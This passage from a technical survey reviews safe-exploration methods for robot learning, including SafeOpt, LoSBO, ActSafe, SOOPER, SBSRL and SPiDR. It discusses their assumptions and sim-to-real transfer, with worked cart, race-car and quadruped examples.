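| Norm bound 10 (correct) | 0 | 0 | 30.4% | 82.5% |
| Norm bound 20 (too high) | 0 | 0 | 68.3% | 76.7% |
| LoSBO | 0 | 0 | 0.02% | 90.9% |

SafeOpt was safe with the correct norm bound but often could not start exploring, and with twice that bound it failed to start in most runs. Setting a very high bound for safety is therefore impractical. An incorrect length scale can also cause violations. SafeOpt became unsafe when the length scale was four times too long, even with the correct norm bound.

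Sukhija and colleagues concede that the assumptions are hard to verify but note that researchers have safely applied methods that rely on them to many systems. For the Franka arm, they used a simulator to find plausible ranges for the kernel and $\beta$, then refined some other settings in careful experiments on the robot. Fiedler and colleagues reply that such tuning is not possible on a system where no failure is acceptable, because even the first trial must be safe. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that nobody can currently ensure that SafeOpt-type algorithms relying on a norm bound are safe in practice.

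The evidence is compatible with both positions. The hardware studies show that a reasonable guess can work on a few robots with smooth responses and a good starting point, but they do not test whether the guess was a valid bound. On the artificial functions, the risk varied from one function to another. With $\beta=2$, the average violation rate was 4%, but the rate on the worst function was seven times as high.

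### A limit on the slope instead

LoSBO ("Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization") does not use the Gaussian process to decide what is safe. It assumes a *Lipschitz bound* $L$, which is a limit on how much the score can change per unit of gain, and a limit $E$ on the measurement error. A trial at $a_n$ with score $y_n$ then makes every setting $a$ safe for which

$$y_n-E-L\,|a-a_n|\ \ge\ J_{\min}$$

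The left side is the lowest possible score at $a$. If $L$ and $E$ are correct, the guarantee holds with certainty rather than with high probability. The method still uses the Gaussian process to choose which safe setting to test, but an error in its kernel or in $\beta$ can only make the search less efficient.

Suppose the cart's score changes by at most 2 per unit of gain and the measurement error is at most 0.1. The first trial scores 1.0, so gains within 0.45 of the tested gain are safe, which gives the same range on the grid as before, from 0.6 to 1.4. After the trial at 1.4 scores 1.3, the safe set extends only to 2.0, so LoSBO does not test the dangerous gain of 2.2.

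In LoSBO, one steep section of the score function forces a high $L$ everywhere. If the score can fall by 10 per unit near the point where the cart becomes unstable, the first trial shows only that gains within 0.09 of the tested one are safe. That is less than one grid step, so the search cannot start. Unlike SafeOpt, LoSBO also has no proof that it will eventually explore everything it can safely reach. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it can get stuck in unusual cases, although they did not observe this.

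Its strong results in the table also depend on information that is unavailable for a real robot, because the researchers calculated $L$ from the true function and added 10%. They argue that engineers can at least relate a slope to their experience of how sensitive a system is. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) counters that estimating $L$ is about as hard as estimating the norm.

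That paper instead estimates the norm from data and proves that the resulting algorithm is safe. It builds on an approach similar to that of *PACSBO* (2024), which also doesn't require a known bound. But the trials that supply the data already have to be safe. *Meta-Learning Priors for Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Rothfuss, Koenig and colleagues, 2023) uses data from earlier, similar tasks to learn the Gaussian process's prior. This sped up the search on a high-precision motion system while maintaining safety, but it still requires the new task to resemble the old ones.

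### More gains and local searches

SafeOpt computes its sets on a grid that grows exponentially with the number of gains. With 100 values per gain, two gains have 10,000 combinations and six have a trillion. Fiedler and colleagues consider grid-based versions impractical for more than three gains. Random samples can replace the full grid, but they may miss good settings.

Researchers have found several ways around the grid:

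- Searching along lines. A method by Kirschner and colleagues (2019) optimizes along one line through the space of gains at a time. A line needs only about 100 grid points, however many gains there are. But if the safe region is a narrow diagonal strip, a line in the wrong direction soon leaves it, and the search may need many lines to make progress.
- Moving a swarm. In the variant of SafeOpt that Sukhija and colleagues tested on the Franka arm, a group of candidate settings moves through the continuous space. *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques* (2021) explains that the algorithm treats a candidate as safe if its lower bound is above the threshold, and adds it to the safe set only if it is far enough from the settings already there. The safety guarantees of this version are only heuristic.
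- Searching local regions. Fiedler and colleagues' LoS-GP-UCB uses the fact that each trial in LoSBO creates a ball of safe settings with radius $(y_n-E-J_{\min})/L$. It searches each ball separately with standard optimization software, so it needs no grid and keeps LoSBO's safety guarantee.

These methods reduce the computation but not the number of trials needed to cover a large space. The cart's trial at a gain of 1.4 establishes that gains within 0.6 of it are safe, which covers 40% of the range from 0 to 3. With six gains that each have this range, a ball of the same radius covers about 0.03% of the space.

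SafeOpt also uses trials to enlarge the safe set in places irrelevant to the optimum. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (2019) found that this hurts performance more with two variables than with one, because the safe set's boundary contains more points in two dimensions.

### When the robot changes

The basic method assumes that the same gains always have the same expected score, but a heavier load or a worn joint can change it. The original SafeOpt never removes gains from its safe set, so it may repeat gains that have become dangerous. Berkenkamp and colleagues' version recalculates the safe set after every trial, but it gives old scores as much weight as new ones, so ten good trials from before the change can outweigh one bad trial after it.

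If the robot can measure what has changed, the Gaussian process can include it as an extra input, called a *context*. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* uses contexts to transfer knowledge safely to new situations, and Widmer and colleagues did the same with gaits. For example, a delivery robot could weigh its load and use only gains that are safe for that weight. The model needs a known safe setting for each new context, or enough data from similar contexts to infer one. Contexts do not protect against changes the robot does not measure, such as a joint that gradually loosens.

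## Exploration with learned models and uncertainty estimates

SafeOpt gets a single score from each trial, so it can tune only a few gains. A neural-network policy has thousands of parameters and needs more information per trial. A five-second run at 20 Hz provides this information in 100 steps, each showing how the robot moved after a particular command. *Safe model-based reinforcement learning* fits a model of the robot's motion to these steps, then tests new policies in the model before the robot runs them.

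### Models with error bars

The model predicts the next state from the current state and action:

$$s_{t+1}=f(s_t,a_t)+w_t$$

Here $f$ is the unknown dynamics and $w_t$ is random noise. A Gaussian process can model $f$, giving a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each state variable. Its computing time grows with the cube of the number of data points, so researchers usually switch to neural networks for larger problems.

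A single network gives no indication of where it lacks data. An *ensemble* is a group of $M$ networks that learn the same task from different random starting weights. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual formulas for its prediction and its disagreement:

$$\mu(s,a)=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}f_m(s,a),\qquad u(s,a)=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big\|f_m(s,a)-\mu(s,a)\big\|^2$$

*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the networks in an ensemble converge to the same predictions where they have data and disagree elsewhere. Their disagreement can therefore be used to estimate *epistemic uncertainty*, the uncertainty that more data can remove.

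Suppose five networks predict that full braking slows the cart at 1.7, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.3 m/s². The mean is 2.0 and the standard deviation is 0.2. From 1 m/s, the cart needs 0.25 m to stop at the mean deceleration, 0.29 m at the lowest prediction, and 0.31 m at two standard deviations below the mean. If the true value is 1.8 m/s², the cart needs 0.28 m, so a policy that relies on the mean hits the wall.

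Training a policy in a learned model makes the model's errors more dangerous, because training searches for the behavior with the highest predicted reward. If the model wrongly predicts that a cart can stop within 5 cm, the best policy in the model brakes 5 cm from the wall.

The usual remedy is to consider every model that is compatible with the data:

$$\mathcal F_n=\big\{f:\ |f-\mu_n|\le\beta_n\,\sigma_n\big\}$$

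After $n$ episodes, a policy $\pi$ counts as safe only if its expected cost stays within the budget $d$ in the worst of these models:

$$\max_{f\in\mathcal F_n} J_c(\pi,f)\le d$$

This is pessimism about safety. The planner also favours policies that visit states where $\sigma_n$ is large. Data from those states shrink $\mathcal F_n$, so more policies pass the safety test. Yang, Zheng and Li prove that their version of this cycle never shrinks the safe zone or makes the model less certain, and that it converges to an equilibrium. On classic control tasks, it converged within a few iterations without a safety violation.

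### From a pendulum to ActSafe

*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) defined safety through the *region of attraction*, the set of states from which a policy always brings the system back to its goal. For a pendulum kept upright by a weak motor, this region includes small tilts but not large ones.

A *Lyapunov function* $v$ can locate the region. It is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else, like height in a bowl. If every step from below a certain height leads further down, the system can never climb out. With an uncertain model, even the worst plausible step must lead down:

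$$v\big(\mu_n(s,a)\big)+L_v\,\beta_n\,\sigma_n(s,a)\ <\ v(s)-L_{\Delta v}\,\tau,\qquad a=\pi(s)$$

The constant $L_v$ limits how quickly $v$ changes with the state. A computer can check this condition only at grid points, so the last term adds a margin for the states in between, which are at most $\tau$ from the nearest grid point.

The algorithm starts with a policy that is safe near the goal. It finds the largest region where the condition holds. Among the state-action pairs that would certainly keep the system inside that region, it picks the most uncertain one. It tries that action in that state, updates the Gaussian process and improves the policy.

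Berkenkamp and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated pendulum. The initial model had too low a mass and no friction. After 50 measurements, the known safe region had grown considerably but was still inside the true one, and the pendulum had never fallen. In an earlier version, *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems* (2016), a model with the wrong mass and friction, used without error bars, predicted a safe region that included unsafe states.

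In their test, Berkenkamp and colleagues set $\beta=2$ because the theoretical value made learning slow. The guarantee therefore covers each state separately rather than all of them at once. The grid also limits the method to systems with few state variables. Wendl and colleagues add that the method relies on someone resetting the system at every time step.

As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ActSafe*, dropped the grid and applied the worst-case budget directly to whole policies. Their method has two phases. For a fixed number of episodes, the robot ignores the task and runs the safe policy with the highest predicted uncertainty along its path:

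$$\max_{\pi}\ \max_{f\in\mathcal F_n}\ \mathbb E_{\pi,f}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\|\sigma_n(s_t,a_t)\|\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{f'\in\mathcal F_n}J_c(\pi,f')\le d$$

After that, it maximises the task reward under the same constraint. The separate exploration phase matters because the best policy may lie outside the initial safe set. A robot that only pursues reward may never collect the data needed to show that this policy is safe.

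Yarden As and colleagues prove that every episode meets the budget with high probability and that the method finds a nearly optimal policy in a finite number of episodes. Their bound on that number can be enormous, since doubling the length of an episode multiplies it by at least 64.

All of the experiments were simulated. With Gaussian processes, ActSafe incurred no safety cost while exploring a pendulum task and a cart-pole task. A version that used only the mean model did incur safety cost, but it reached a higher final reward. For tasks with camera images, As and colleagues used an ensemble of neural networks and gave the robot 200,000 warm-up steps in which violations did not count, which they describe as practice in a supervised setting. At 20 Hz, these steps would take almost three hours on a real robot, which would need other safety measures during that time.

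### SOOPER step by step

SOOPER ("Safe Online Optimism for Pessimistic Expansion in RL"), the method of Wendl and colleagues, needs no separate exploration phase. It works as follows:

1. Obtain a cautious prior policy $\hat\pi$ from a simulator or from recorded data. It may perform poorly, but it must meet the budget in every model that is plausible at the start.
2. Estimate the cost of trying an action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the prior policy. Finding the worst model in $\mathcal F_n$ would take too much computation, so SOOPER uses the mean model and adds a penalty for uncertainty:

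$$Q_{c,n}(s,a)=\mathbb E_{\hat\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(c(s_t,a_t)+\lambda\,\|\sigma_n(s_t,a_t)\|\big)\,\Big|\,s_0=s,\ a_0=a\Big]$$

3. Let the new policy propose an action at each step. The robot carries it out only if the cost so far plus the predicted cost is below the budget:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{t-1}\gamma^k c_k+\gamma^t\,Q_{c,n}(s_t,a_t)<d$$

4. Otherwise, let the prior policy choose the action.
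5. After the episode, update the model with the new data, train the new policy inside the model, and return to step 2.

Suppose a small race car has a budget of 5 and has already used 2 by bumping into a tyre. It is now at step 100, the discount factor is 0.99 and $\lambda$ is 5. Future costs therefore count for $0.99^{100}\approx0.37$ of their value. The policy proposes a turn:

| Proposed turn | Predicted cost | Total uncertainty | Penalised estimate $Q$ | Past cost plus discounted $Q$ | Who steers |
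|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 3.0 | 0.4 | 5.0 | 3.83 | New policy |
| Tight | 4.0 | 1.0 | 9.0 | 5.29 | Prior policy |
| Tight, after more data | 4.0 | 0.5 | 6.5 | 4.38 | New policy |

The predicted cost of the tight turn is the same in both rows. At first, the check rejects the turn because the model's predictions of what follows are too uncertain. Later episodes halve the uncertainty, and the check then allows the car to try it.

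In step 5, the new policy trains in the model, so its crashes do no damage. Each simulated episode ends when the check would call the prior policy. The new policy's last reward is a pessimistic estimate of what the prior policy would earn from that point on. If this estimate is 4 and a careful route around the tyre would earn 7 without a fallback, the new policy learns to take the careful route. SAILR also ends episodes at a takeover, but it uses a final reward that the user must choose instead of an estimate of what the backup would have earned.

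This training problem no longer includes the safety budget, so an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can solve it. A bonus for uncertain states encourages the policy to explore while it learns the task. Wendl and colleagues prove that the average shortfall in reward compared with the best safe policy shrinks toward zero as the number of episodes grows. In simulations without the early endings, the policy did not learn to avoid the fallback, and costs remained high.

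The prior policy also speeds up learning. In a simulated navigation task with a small goal, SOOPER started from a policy trained on a larger goal. A version of SAILR with the same starting policy and simple braking as its backup also met the budget but learned more slowly. Two variants whose new policy started from random weights did not learn the task within 200 episodes.

### SBSRL and its stopping rule

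Vignola and colleagues argue that uncertainty penalties can make a policy too cautious and that exploration bonuses need careful tuning. Their method, SBSRL ("Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning"), draws $M$ complete models $f^1,\dots,f^M$ from the Gaussian process and requires the policy to meet a slightly tightened budget in each of them:

$$J_c(\pi,f^m)\le d-\Delta\quad\text{for every } m=1,\dots,M$$

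With enough samples, at least one model is very likely to closely match the real robot. The margin $\Delta$ covers the remaining difference. In the example with five braking estimates, the cart would have to stop in time even if it braked at 1.7 m/s², with a little distance to spare.

SBSRL also enforces exploration with a constraint that the total uncertainty along the policy's predicted path must exceed a threshold. The constraint has no effect if the policy with the highest reward already meets it. Otherwise, the robot must use a more informative policy.

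The algorithm stops when no policy satisfies both the safety constraint and the exploration constraint. At that point, every safe policy leads through states that the model already predicts well, so further exploration would reveal little. The algorithm then returns the safe policy with the highest predicted reward. Vignola and colleagues prove that the algorithm stops after a finite number of episodes and that the returned policy is nearly optimal among the safe policies it can reach gradually. As with SafeOpt, the algorithm may never find a better policy in a separate safe region.

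In simulation with Gaussian processes, SBSRL met the budget in every episode of a pendulum task and a cart-pole task. Enforcing the constraint only in the mean model led to violations in both tasks.

### Two experiments on a real race car

Both methods learned on the same kind of fast remote-controlled car, which receives 60 commands per second. A motion-capture system tracks the car, which has to reach a goal behind tyres without hitting them.

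Wendl and colleagues placed three tyres in front of the goal and trained the prior policy in a simulator, and SOOPER then continued learning on the real car. Over five training runs with different random seeds, the final policy earned about twice the prior policy's reward, and the cost stayed within the budget throughout. They repeated the experiment with a prior policy trained on 25,000 recorded steps, about ten minutes of real driving. SOOPER again improved on the prior policy and met the constraint in five runs.

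Vignola and colleagues also began with 25,000 real steps, collected with a safe but mediocre policy. They replaced the Gaussian process with an ensemble of five networks. To handle delays, they gave the networks 45 inputs, which included recent measurements and commands as well as the current ones. In three training runs of 75 episodes each, SBSRL improved on the prior policy's reward and kept the cost within the budget.

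Another version enforced the constraint only on the average of the five cost estimates. It started with the same data and networks but incurred higher costs during training. This comparison isolates the effect of pessimism on a real robot, although three runs are too few to measure the size of the effect precisely.

The car could hit some tyres and still meet the budget. The cost of a collision is the car's kinetic energy, so hitting a tyre at 2 m/s has four times the cost of hitting it at 1 m/s. Vignola and colleagues set their budget to 15 to allow light contact. Both teams report averages over their runs, which can hide a single bad run.

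### What the guarantees assume

The proofs for ActSafe, SOOPER and SBSRL limit expected cost, which still allows an occasional severe collision. SOOPER's running check accounts for costs already incurred in the current episode, but one hard collision can exceed the whole budget before the prior policy takes over. SOOPER's guarantee also applies to discounted cost, so later collisions count for less.

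The error bars must contain the robot's true motion. For Gaussian processes, the proofs assume a known bound on the norm of the unknown function, but Fiedler and colleagues say nobody can derive this bound from ordinary engineering knowledge. This problem is more serious here because the bound must hold for every state variable of the robot, not just for one score.

The prior policy must be safe as well. SOOPER's theory requires that, from every state, this policy's expected future cost is no higher than that of the best policy within the budget. An engineer can test a cautious driving policy from many starting points, but not from every speed and angle at which a new policy might hand control to it.

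Someone also has to put the robot back at the start after each episode, which Vignola and colleagues acknowledge is difficult in practice. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) removes this requirement. The robot learns during one continuous run and must respect its limits at every moment with high probability, which is stricter than a budget on average cost.

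At each planning step, the method looks for a plan that returns to a known safe set in every plausible model and reaches an informative state in at least one of them. If the robot reaches that state, it collects the intended data. If it ends up elsewhere, the deviation reveals an error in the model. The robot doesn't have to complete the return, as long as it is able to. However, the proof requires a known norm bound and an initial safe set.

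### Where neural networks leave the theory behind

The race-car results come from neural networks, but the proofs use Gaussian processes (GPs). Vignola and colleagues call their network version an empirical heuristic that "does not inherit the GP theorems". For a robot with the car's seven state variables, a norm bound of 2 and a 5% chance of failure, their formula requires at least 3.6 million sampled models. They used five networks on the car and 30 samples in the GP simulations. They note that the formula covers the worst case and that far fewer samples were enough in practice.

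SOOPER's penalty weight has a similar problem. The theorem sets it to

$$\lambda=\bar C\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{(1+\sqrt{d_s})\,\beta}{\sigma_w}$$

where $\bar C$ is the larger of the maximum cost and the kernel's maximum value, $d_s$ is the number of state variables and $\sigma_w$ is the size of the noise. With $\bar C=1$, $\gamma=0.99$, $d_s=7$, $\beta=2$ and $\sigma_w=0.1$, the weight is about 7,200. An uncertainty of just 0.001 would then count as much as seven steps at maximum cost, and the prior policy would almost always be in control. In simulation, Wendl and colleagues tried several weights and found that larger ones made it more reliable that the robot met the constraint, while smaller ones gave higher rewards.

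An ensemble's predictions can also be close together and still wrong. If all five networks learned the cart's braking on a dry floor, they will all predict a deceleration of about 2 m/s² even when the floor is wet and the true value is 1.2 m/s². Differences between their predictions can reveal an unfamiliar state, but not a change that the robot's sensors do not measure.

Findings differ on how reliable these estimates are. Wendl and colleagues found their ensemble's estimates reliable in practice. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) studied models that compress camera images before predicting motion, the kind ActSafe uses for its image tasks. It found that ensembles of these models gave less reliable uncertainty estimates than a small, separate ensemble trained alongside a single model.

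Errors also build up when the model feeds each prediction into the next. At 60 Hz, predicting two seconds of driving takes 120 consecutive predictions. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) therefore recommends checking how disagreement, predicted cost and the accuracy of the error bars change over a long prediction, not just one step.

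## Starting from simulation, and what safety is lost in transfer

SOOPER's race car began with a cautious policy from a simulator, and most learning robots now start in a similar way. Early failures in a simulator do no physical damage, and it can run thousands of copies of the robot at once. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) ran 200 million training steps in under an hour on one graphics card. At 50 commands per second, a single robot would need more than six weeks running nonstop to take as many steps.

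The policy then has to work on a machine that the simulator only approximates. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) describes the sim-to-real gap as many smaller gaps, which arise because simulators don't reproduce various physical effects accurately. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) warns that a policy may still succeed at its task on hardware while relying on a safety assumption that no longer holds.

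### Domain randomization

*Domain randomization* trains one policy in many versions of the simulator. Each version has its own physical parameters $\xi$, such as mass, friction, motor strength and delay, which the program draws at random from ranges that an engineer has chosen. For a robot with a camera, the program can also vary the camera's position, the room layout and the wall textures. The hope is that the real world resembles some of these versions. With a safety budget $d$, the problem becomes

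$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb E_{\xi}\big[J_r(\pi,\xi)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb E_{\xi}\big[J_c(\pi,\xi)\big]\le d$$

The constraint limits only the average cost over all versions. Suppose five equally likely versions of the cart brake at 1.6, 1.8, 2.0, 2.2 and 2.4 m/s², and a policy always starts braking 0.30 m from the wall at 1 m/s. It crashes only in the version with the weakest brakes, which needs 0.31 m to stop. The average is 0.2 crashes per episode, so the policy meets a budget of 0.2. But if the real cart brakes at 1.6 m/s², it crashes in every episode.

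Wider ranges don't always solve this. As and colleagues trained a simulated race car while varying a throttle parameter, first between 0.4 and 0.6 and eventually between 0.1 and 0.9. In a more realistic simulator, the policy exceeded its budget even with the widest range. The training simulator ignored the forces between the tyres and the ground, and varying the throttle cannot fully make up for that. Randomization can also make a policy too cautious to use the robot's full abilities, as *SLowRL* notes. Engineers can also adjust the ranges with data from the real robot, but they have to run the robot first to collect it.

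### How a slippery floor moves the safe boundary

Suppose the cart brakes through friction between its wheels and the floor. In the simulator, the friction coefficient is 0.20, which allows a deceleration of about 2 m/s². The real floor is smoother, with a coefficient of 0.15, which allows only about 1.5 m/s². From 1 m/s, the braking formula $v^2/(2b)$ gives a stopping distance of about 0.33 m instead of 0.25 m. At this speed, every position between 0.25 and 0.33 m from the wall is safe in the simulator but unsafe on the real floor. At 2 m/s, the same change in friction moves the boundary from 1.00 to 1.33 m.

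This can break the policy, the constraint threshold and the safety critic separately:

- The policy learned to brake at 0.30 m, which left 5 cm to spare in the simulator. On the real floor, the cart hits the wall at about 0.3 m/s.
- The threshold came from simulated braking tests. The engineer counted a violation whenever the cart was still moving at 1 m/s less than 0.28 m from the wall. A retrained policy could obey this rule perfectly on the real floor and still crash.
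- The critic predicts a margin of 5 cm at 0.30 m, although the true margin is −3 cm. If the recovery policy takes over at the predicted boundary of 0.25 m, it brakes as hard as it can and hits the wall at 0.5 m/s.

The policy and the critic meant to catch its mistakes both learned from the same wrong friction value, so they fail in the same situations. The critic therefore adds much less protection than its accuracy in the simulator suggests.

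A policy can remain safe when transferred to a real robot even if its performance declines. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) tested a cautious navigation policy on a wheeled Jackal robot. The policy's success rate fell from 98.3% in simulation to 90.0% in 500 real trials, but its safety rate barely changed, from 99.1% to 99.2%. The laboratory matched the simulated layout, so the trials did not show how the policy would do in an unfamiliar building.

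Simulation and hardware do not always agree this closely. In *MANIGUARD*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested policies for household tasks in simulation and on a real Franka arm. The safety results agreed only partially, so the team regards simulation as a useful but imperfect indication of safety problems on the real robot. The simulated and real scenes matched only approximately, and the policies had learned from demonstrations rather than by trial and error.

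### SPiDR's penalty for disagreement

SPiDR ("Sim-to-real via Pessimistic Domain Randomization") aims to make the first run on the real robot safe, without any training there. It starts from a bound on the real robot's expected cost:

$$J_c^{\text{real}}(\pi)\ \le\ \mathbb E_{\xi}\big[J_c(\pi,\xi)\big]+\frac{\gamma L_C}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E\big[D(s,a)\big]$$

$D(s,a)$ is the distance between the next states in the simulator and on the real robot, averaged over the states and actions that the policy uses in simulation. $L_C$ limits how quickly the expected future cost can change with the state. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $L_C=1$, an average error of 0.001 per step can add 0.1 to the cost. A policy that uses its whole budget in simulation could therefore exceed it on the real robot.

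Nobody can compute $D$ without data from the real robot. As and colleagues therefore replace it with the disagreement between $n$ randomized simulators. At each training step, all of them predict the next state from the same state and action, and the algorithm adds up the variances of the predictions over the state variables $j$:

$$\tilde c(s,a)=c(s,a)+\lambda\sum_j \mathrm{Var}\big(s'_{1,j},\dots,s'_{n,j}\big)$$

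An ordinary constrained learning algorithm then keeps the expected total of $\tilde c$ within the budget.

Suppose three simulated carts brake at 1.6, 2.0 and 2.4 m/s². After one step of full braking from 1 m/s, their speeds are 0.92, 0.90 and 0.88 m/s, with a variance of about 0.00027. With $\lambda=1{,}000$, the penalty is 0.27 per step, or 2.7 for the ten steps of a typical stop. Braking at half strength takes 20 steps, but the simulated speeds differ by only half as much, so the variance is a quarter as large and the penalty for the whole stop is 1.3. If the budget is 2, the policy has to start braking earlier and more gently, which leaves some braking power in reserve if the real floor is slippery.

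As and colleagues prove that the real robot meets its budget if the penalty is at least as large as the error term in the bound. Disagreement among the simulators' predictions is a good substitute for that error only under further assumptions, mainly that the real robot behaves much like the randomized simulators. If all the simulators omit the same effect, their predictions can match but be wrong, and the penalty will then be too small.

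The hardware tests used a remote-controlled race car and a Unitree Go1 quadruped. The car's cost measured how hard it hit obstacles. The quadruped incurred a cost whenever a joint went beyond 75% of its range, because its legs can collide with each other and make it fall. The researchers trained each policy only in simulation, with five random seeds. They then tested it in five real trials on the car or ten on the quadruped.

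Ordinary domain randomization met the constraint in simulation but clearly violated it on both robots, while SPiDR met it on both. SPiDR also earned more reward on the car, because the ordinary policy often drove too fast and overshot the goal. On the quadruped, SPiDR completed every trial without falling, while RAMU, an earlier robust method, followed the commands in about 12% of trials and fell in the rest. However, RAMU trained in a single version of the simulator, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of SPiDR's penalty.

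The penalty is more selective than a tighter budget. On the real car, As and colleagues also tried ordinary domain randomization with a simulated budget of 7.5 and then of zero. Both budgets lowered the cost on the car, but not enough to meet the constraint. With a budget of zero, the algorithm did not find a policy that satisfied the constraint even in simulation.

The main practical difficulty is choosing $\lambda$. The recommended procedure is to start with a large value and lower it over repeated tests on the real robot until the measured cost is close to the budget. The first run can be safe without real data if the initial $\lambda$ is large enough, but the final balance between safety and performance depends on those tests. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) raises the same point and presents a method, Dejavu, that did not need such tuning in its three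 test tasks, all of which were simulated.

### A stage between the simulator and the real robot

*Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* (Hsu, Ren and colleagues, 2022) adds a training stage before the robot enters the real environment, much as engineers usually test an autonomous car on a closed track before it drives in traffic. In the Sim stage, the robot trains in widely varied simulated environments, where collisions don't matter. In the Lab stage, it trains in more specific and realistic ones and tries to avoid collisions while learning. It then goes to the real environment without further training.

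Before the Lab stage, two policies learn together in the Sim stage, one to pursue the task and the other to keep the robot away from obstacles. A worst-margin critic, which learns from near misses as well as collisions, determines when the second policy takes over. Without the Sim stage, violations in the Lab stage rose by 11% to 65% in three simulated settings, so a critic from one simulator can be useful in another.

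The Lab stage also provides a lower bound on safety in rooms the robot has not seen. The robot does not learn a single policy but a probability distribution $P$ over policies, which might prefer different routes around a table. If $P_0$ is the distribution after the Sim stage and $\hat S$ is the share of safe runs in $N$ Lab rooms, a standard form of the bound is

$$S_{\text{new}}\ \ge\ \hat S-\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0)+\ln(2\sqrt N/\delta)}{2N}}$$

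The bound holds with probability $1-\delta$. The KL divergence measures how much the Lab stage changed the distribution. If the divergence is 5 and $\delta=0.01$, the guaranteed rate is 25 percentage points below the measured rate with 100 rooms, and 8 points below it with 1,000. In one of the simpler simulated settings, going from 100 to 1,000 rooms raised the safety bound from 79% to 91%, but the safety rate in new simulated rooms was 95% in both cases.

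For the hardware test, the Lab stage used 1,000 realistic simulated rooms. A Ghost Spirit quadruped with a colour camera then had to cross ten real rooms, three times each.

| | Lower bound | New simulated rooms | Real rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No collision | 70.8% | 79.4% | 86.7% |
| Reached the target | 70.1% | 78.6% | 76.7% |

The robot collided in 4 of 30 real trials, compared with 10 when it used SQRL, the best of the other methods in simulation. Both real success rates were above the bounds, but the sample is small. Four collisions in 30 trials are compatible with a true safety rate from about 70% to 95%.

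Hsu and colleagues report bounds of 70% to 90% across their settings, and a 70% guarantee allows collisions in up to 30% of runs. The bound also assumes that the real rooms come from the same distribution as the Lab rooms. The researchers chose real rooms with similar layout and difficulty, but the guarantee may not cover a warehouse or a crowded office. The Lab stage was itself a simulator, so the robot experiment tested a finished policy rather than safe learning on hardware.

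In one real room, the stricter safety threshold was too cautious, although it had given a higher average success rate in simulation than the less strict one. The safety policy kept steering the robot away from the middle of the room, and all three trials ended before the robot reached the target. With the less strict threshold, it reached the target.

### Continuing to learn on the robot

When a policy from a simulator performs poorly on hardware, training can continue there. Smith, Kew and colleagues (2021), in *Legged Robots that Keep on Learning*, did this with an A1 quadruped. In simulation, the robot learned to imitate recorded or hand-animated movements on flat ground. It then repeated the following steps in the real world:

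1. Choose a skill. On the lawn, the robot walked forward or backward, whichever would bring it closer to its starting point.
2. Run the policy for one episode and compute the reward from the robot's own sensors.
3. Stand up with a separate reset policy, if necessary.
4. Update the policy with the same learning algorithm as in simulation, but using only real data.

Before the updates began, the robot collected 5,000 real steps, or about two and a half minutes of movement.

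At first, the robot barely moved on the grass with the forward policy and tended to trip with the backward one. After less than two hours, including battery changes and repairs, it walked reliably in both directions. Indoors, the original policy made it twitch violently and fall on carpet, a doormat and memory foam. The robot learned to step sideways on each surface in less than two and a half hours.

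A policy that adapts without further training may not be enough. In a simulated comparison, two earlier methods estimated the current conditions while the robot ran and adjusted its behaviour to suit them. Both worked well in conditions similar to their training but poorly on a surface with friction far below the training range. The policy from Smith and colleagues also failed there at first but recovered as it continued to learn.

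This system makes falls recoverable but does not try to prevent them. The researchers trained the reset policy in simulation by dropping the robot from about half a metre in random orientations. The policy then stood the real robot up every time on every surface tested, without any real-world training.

### SLowRL

*SLowRL* combines training on the robot with a recovery policy that takes over before a fall. It also greatly reduces the number of parameters that training can change. The method freezes every weight of the simulation-trained policy and adds a small correction to each layer:

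$$h=W_0x+BAx$$

Here $x$ is the layer's input, $W_0$ is the frozen weight matrix, and $A$ and $B$ are the trainable matrices. With a *rank-1* update, $A$ is a single row and $B$ is a single column. A layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs has 65,536 weights, but the rank-1 correction has only 512 trainable values. Because $B$ starts at zero, the robot starts with the policy it learned in simulation.

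While the robot practises, a filter monitors its state. If its tilt is about to exceed a safe limit, for example, a recovery policy brings the robot back to a stable standing position. That policy also comes from simulation, where the researchers varied the robot's mass, friction and outside pushes. The policy doesn't depend on the task, so the same one works for trotting and jumping.

The real-world test trained a Unitree Go2 quadruped to jump, using a motion-capture system to measure the body's position and speed. With the corrections, the mean reward rose from −19 to −7 in 60 minutes of training. Full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, levelled off near −15. Both methods used the same safety filter, so the corrections helped beyond the protection it gave. The failure counts are weaker evidence because the paper reports them inconsistently.

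The headline figure of 46.5% less training time comes from a different experiment, in which a policy moved from one simulator to another. The researchers also compared ranks of 1, 2, 4 and 8 over 75 minutes, and rank 1 gave the highest reward. They argue that the low rank acts as a safety filter. But it restricts only the direction of each layer's change, not its size, so a large enough rank-1 update could still produce dangerous commands.

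Training also has to correct the *reward critic*, the network that predicts future reward. When the researchers adapted only the policy, the critic's error stayed at 0.2 and the robot did not learn a good gait. When they adapted both, the error fell to 0.007. These numbers also appear to come from the test between two simulators.

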